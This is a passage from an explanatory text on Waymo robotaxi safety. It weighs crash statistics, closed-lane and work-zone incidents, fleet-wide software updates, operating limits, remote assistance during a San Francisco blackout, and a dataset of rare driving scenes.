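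The estimate for human drivers is uncertain too. People don't report every minor crash to the police, so Waymo has to correct for the missing ones. A fair comparison also requires similar streets, weather and times of day. These problems are unlikely to account for a reduction as large as 95%, but they make the exact percentage less reliable.

Raw crash counts are a worse guide. Waymo's cars were involved in 536 of the 572 autonomous-vehicle crashes recorded in California in 2026 by 19 November, according to Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026). Without mileage data, that share mainly reflects how many of the state's driverless cars belong to Waymo, and it doesn't show who was at fault. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the fleet grew, while the newspaper's analysis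 of federal data found that the crash rate per million miles was falling.

Waymo also points out that the closed-lane incidents caused no collisions or injuries. With only 11 incidents, that is weak evidence that such incidents are safe. If each had a 24% chance of ending in a collision, independently of the others, the chance of seeing none would still be

0.76^11 = 5%

The true risk may be far lower, since the cars can still detect workers and vehicles in their path. But road crews rely on drivers staying out of a closed lane, and the danger doesn't show up in a crash rate until a car hits someone.

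The overall crash record is also weak evidence about freeway safety. Waymo offered freeway rides in only five of its 15 metropolitan areas and suspended them twice in 2026, so city streets probably account for most of its miles. A fleet can be much safer than human drivers on average and still handle closed freeway lanes badly, just as a classifier with a high average score can fail on rare scenes.

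### One update for the whole fleet

Waymo can correct every car it owns, whereas a human driver who learns not to enter a closed ramp does not pass that lesson on to other drivers. Waymo installed the school-bus update in 12 days and the work-zone update in 13, and it applied the first flood restrictions on the day of the incident.

Shared software can also spread a mistake, as the August 2025 release did with the school buses, and it makes cars more likely to make the same error together. If three human drivers each had an independent 1% chance of missing a closure, all three would miss it once in a million times. Three cars with the same software, approaching the same cones in the same light, might all miss them nearly 1% of the time. This may be why three cars entered the work zone near Burlingame and seven entered construction lanes on a single day in May, although the filings don't establish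 it.

### Keeping the cars away

Most of the remedies for distribution shift described so far are meant to make the training data more like the conditions of use. Operating limits instead restrict use to conditions that the system already handles well, for example by keeping a car off freeways so that it can't enter a closed freeway lane.

Restricting service is quick and doesn't require engineers to know the exact cause, but it works only if they correctly identify which roads to avoid. Suspending all freeway rides is simple, but avoiding only freeways with closed lanes requires knowing where the closures are. Waymo's limits of 6 November did not prevent the three incidents on 9 November. Flood limits depend on predicting where water will collect. Restrictions also make the service less useful and reduce the driverless experience it can gather, which is presumably one reason Waymo keeps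 testing on freeways with specialists in the car.

Live closure data can make the limits more precise. The Phoenix work zones were planned, so someone knew about them before the cars arrived. Waymo's June remedy included operational changes to identify such zones and reduce the chance of entering them. Suppose that a car recognizes 95% of closures by itself and that a data feed lists 90% of them in advance. If the errors are independent, the car enters only

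0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5%

of the closures on its route, compared with 5% without the feed. In practice the errors are probably related. A closure missing from the feed is likely to be an emergency, with fewer cones and no advance signs. If the car misses 20% of those, the figure is 2%. A traffic break can begin within minutes, and no schedule of roadworks will list it.

### Asking a person

The June remedy also let Waymo's remote assistants do more to help a car that has entered a freeway work zone. Remote assistance works best when the car can wait. If an assistant takes ten seconds to answer, a car at 65 mph travels 290 metres before the answer arrives. To use the advice in time, the car first has to slow down or find a safe place to stop, which is difficult between cones and moving traffic.

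The remote assistant may also be wrong, as in the school-bus case in Austin, or may have too many cars to help at once. In December 2025, a substation fire cut power to much of San Francisco, including traffic lights. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but many froze, and the remote service was overloaded. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, which summarizes an investigation by Fast Company, reports nearly 1,600 stops of two minutes or more. People had to remove about 60 cars by hand, and one car held up an ambulance for 40 minutes.

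A robotaxi service that works well on a normal day can fail quickly when conditions across the whole city become unfamiliar. As an invented example, 20 assistants who each need one minute per request can answer 1,200 requests an hour. That is enough if cars send 600 an hour, but if a blackout raises the number to 3,000, the queue grows by 1,800 every hour. Stopping is a safe response for one car that needs help, but not for hundreds, because the waiting cars block the roads for everyone else.

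### Collecting rare scenes

Developers can also train and test on datasets made up mostly of unusual situations. In 2025, Waymo released one for researchers, the Waymo Open Dataset for End-to-End Driving. Its 4,021 recordings show scenes such as construction zones and debris on the road, chosen because they occur in less than 0.03% of everyday driving.

In each test, a system plans the car's path for the next few seconds. Human raters have scored several possible paths, and the system does well if its path is close to one they rated highly. This is fairer than comparing its path only with the recorded driver's, because there may be several good ways around a fallen branch. The scoring can reveal planning errors as well as missed objects, since a system that detects the cones but still steers between them gets a low score.

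A good score would not guarantee that a car could handle the situations in Waymo's recalls. Several of those failures took longer to unfold, such as when a car stopped for a bus and then moved off, or entered a closed lane and kept driving. The collection also contains only situations that Waymo's cars had already encountered and its engineers had picked out as unusual.
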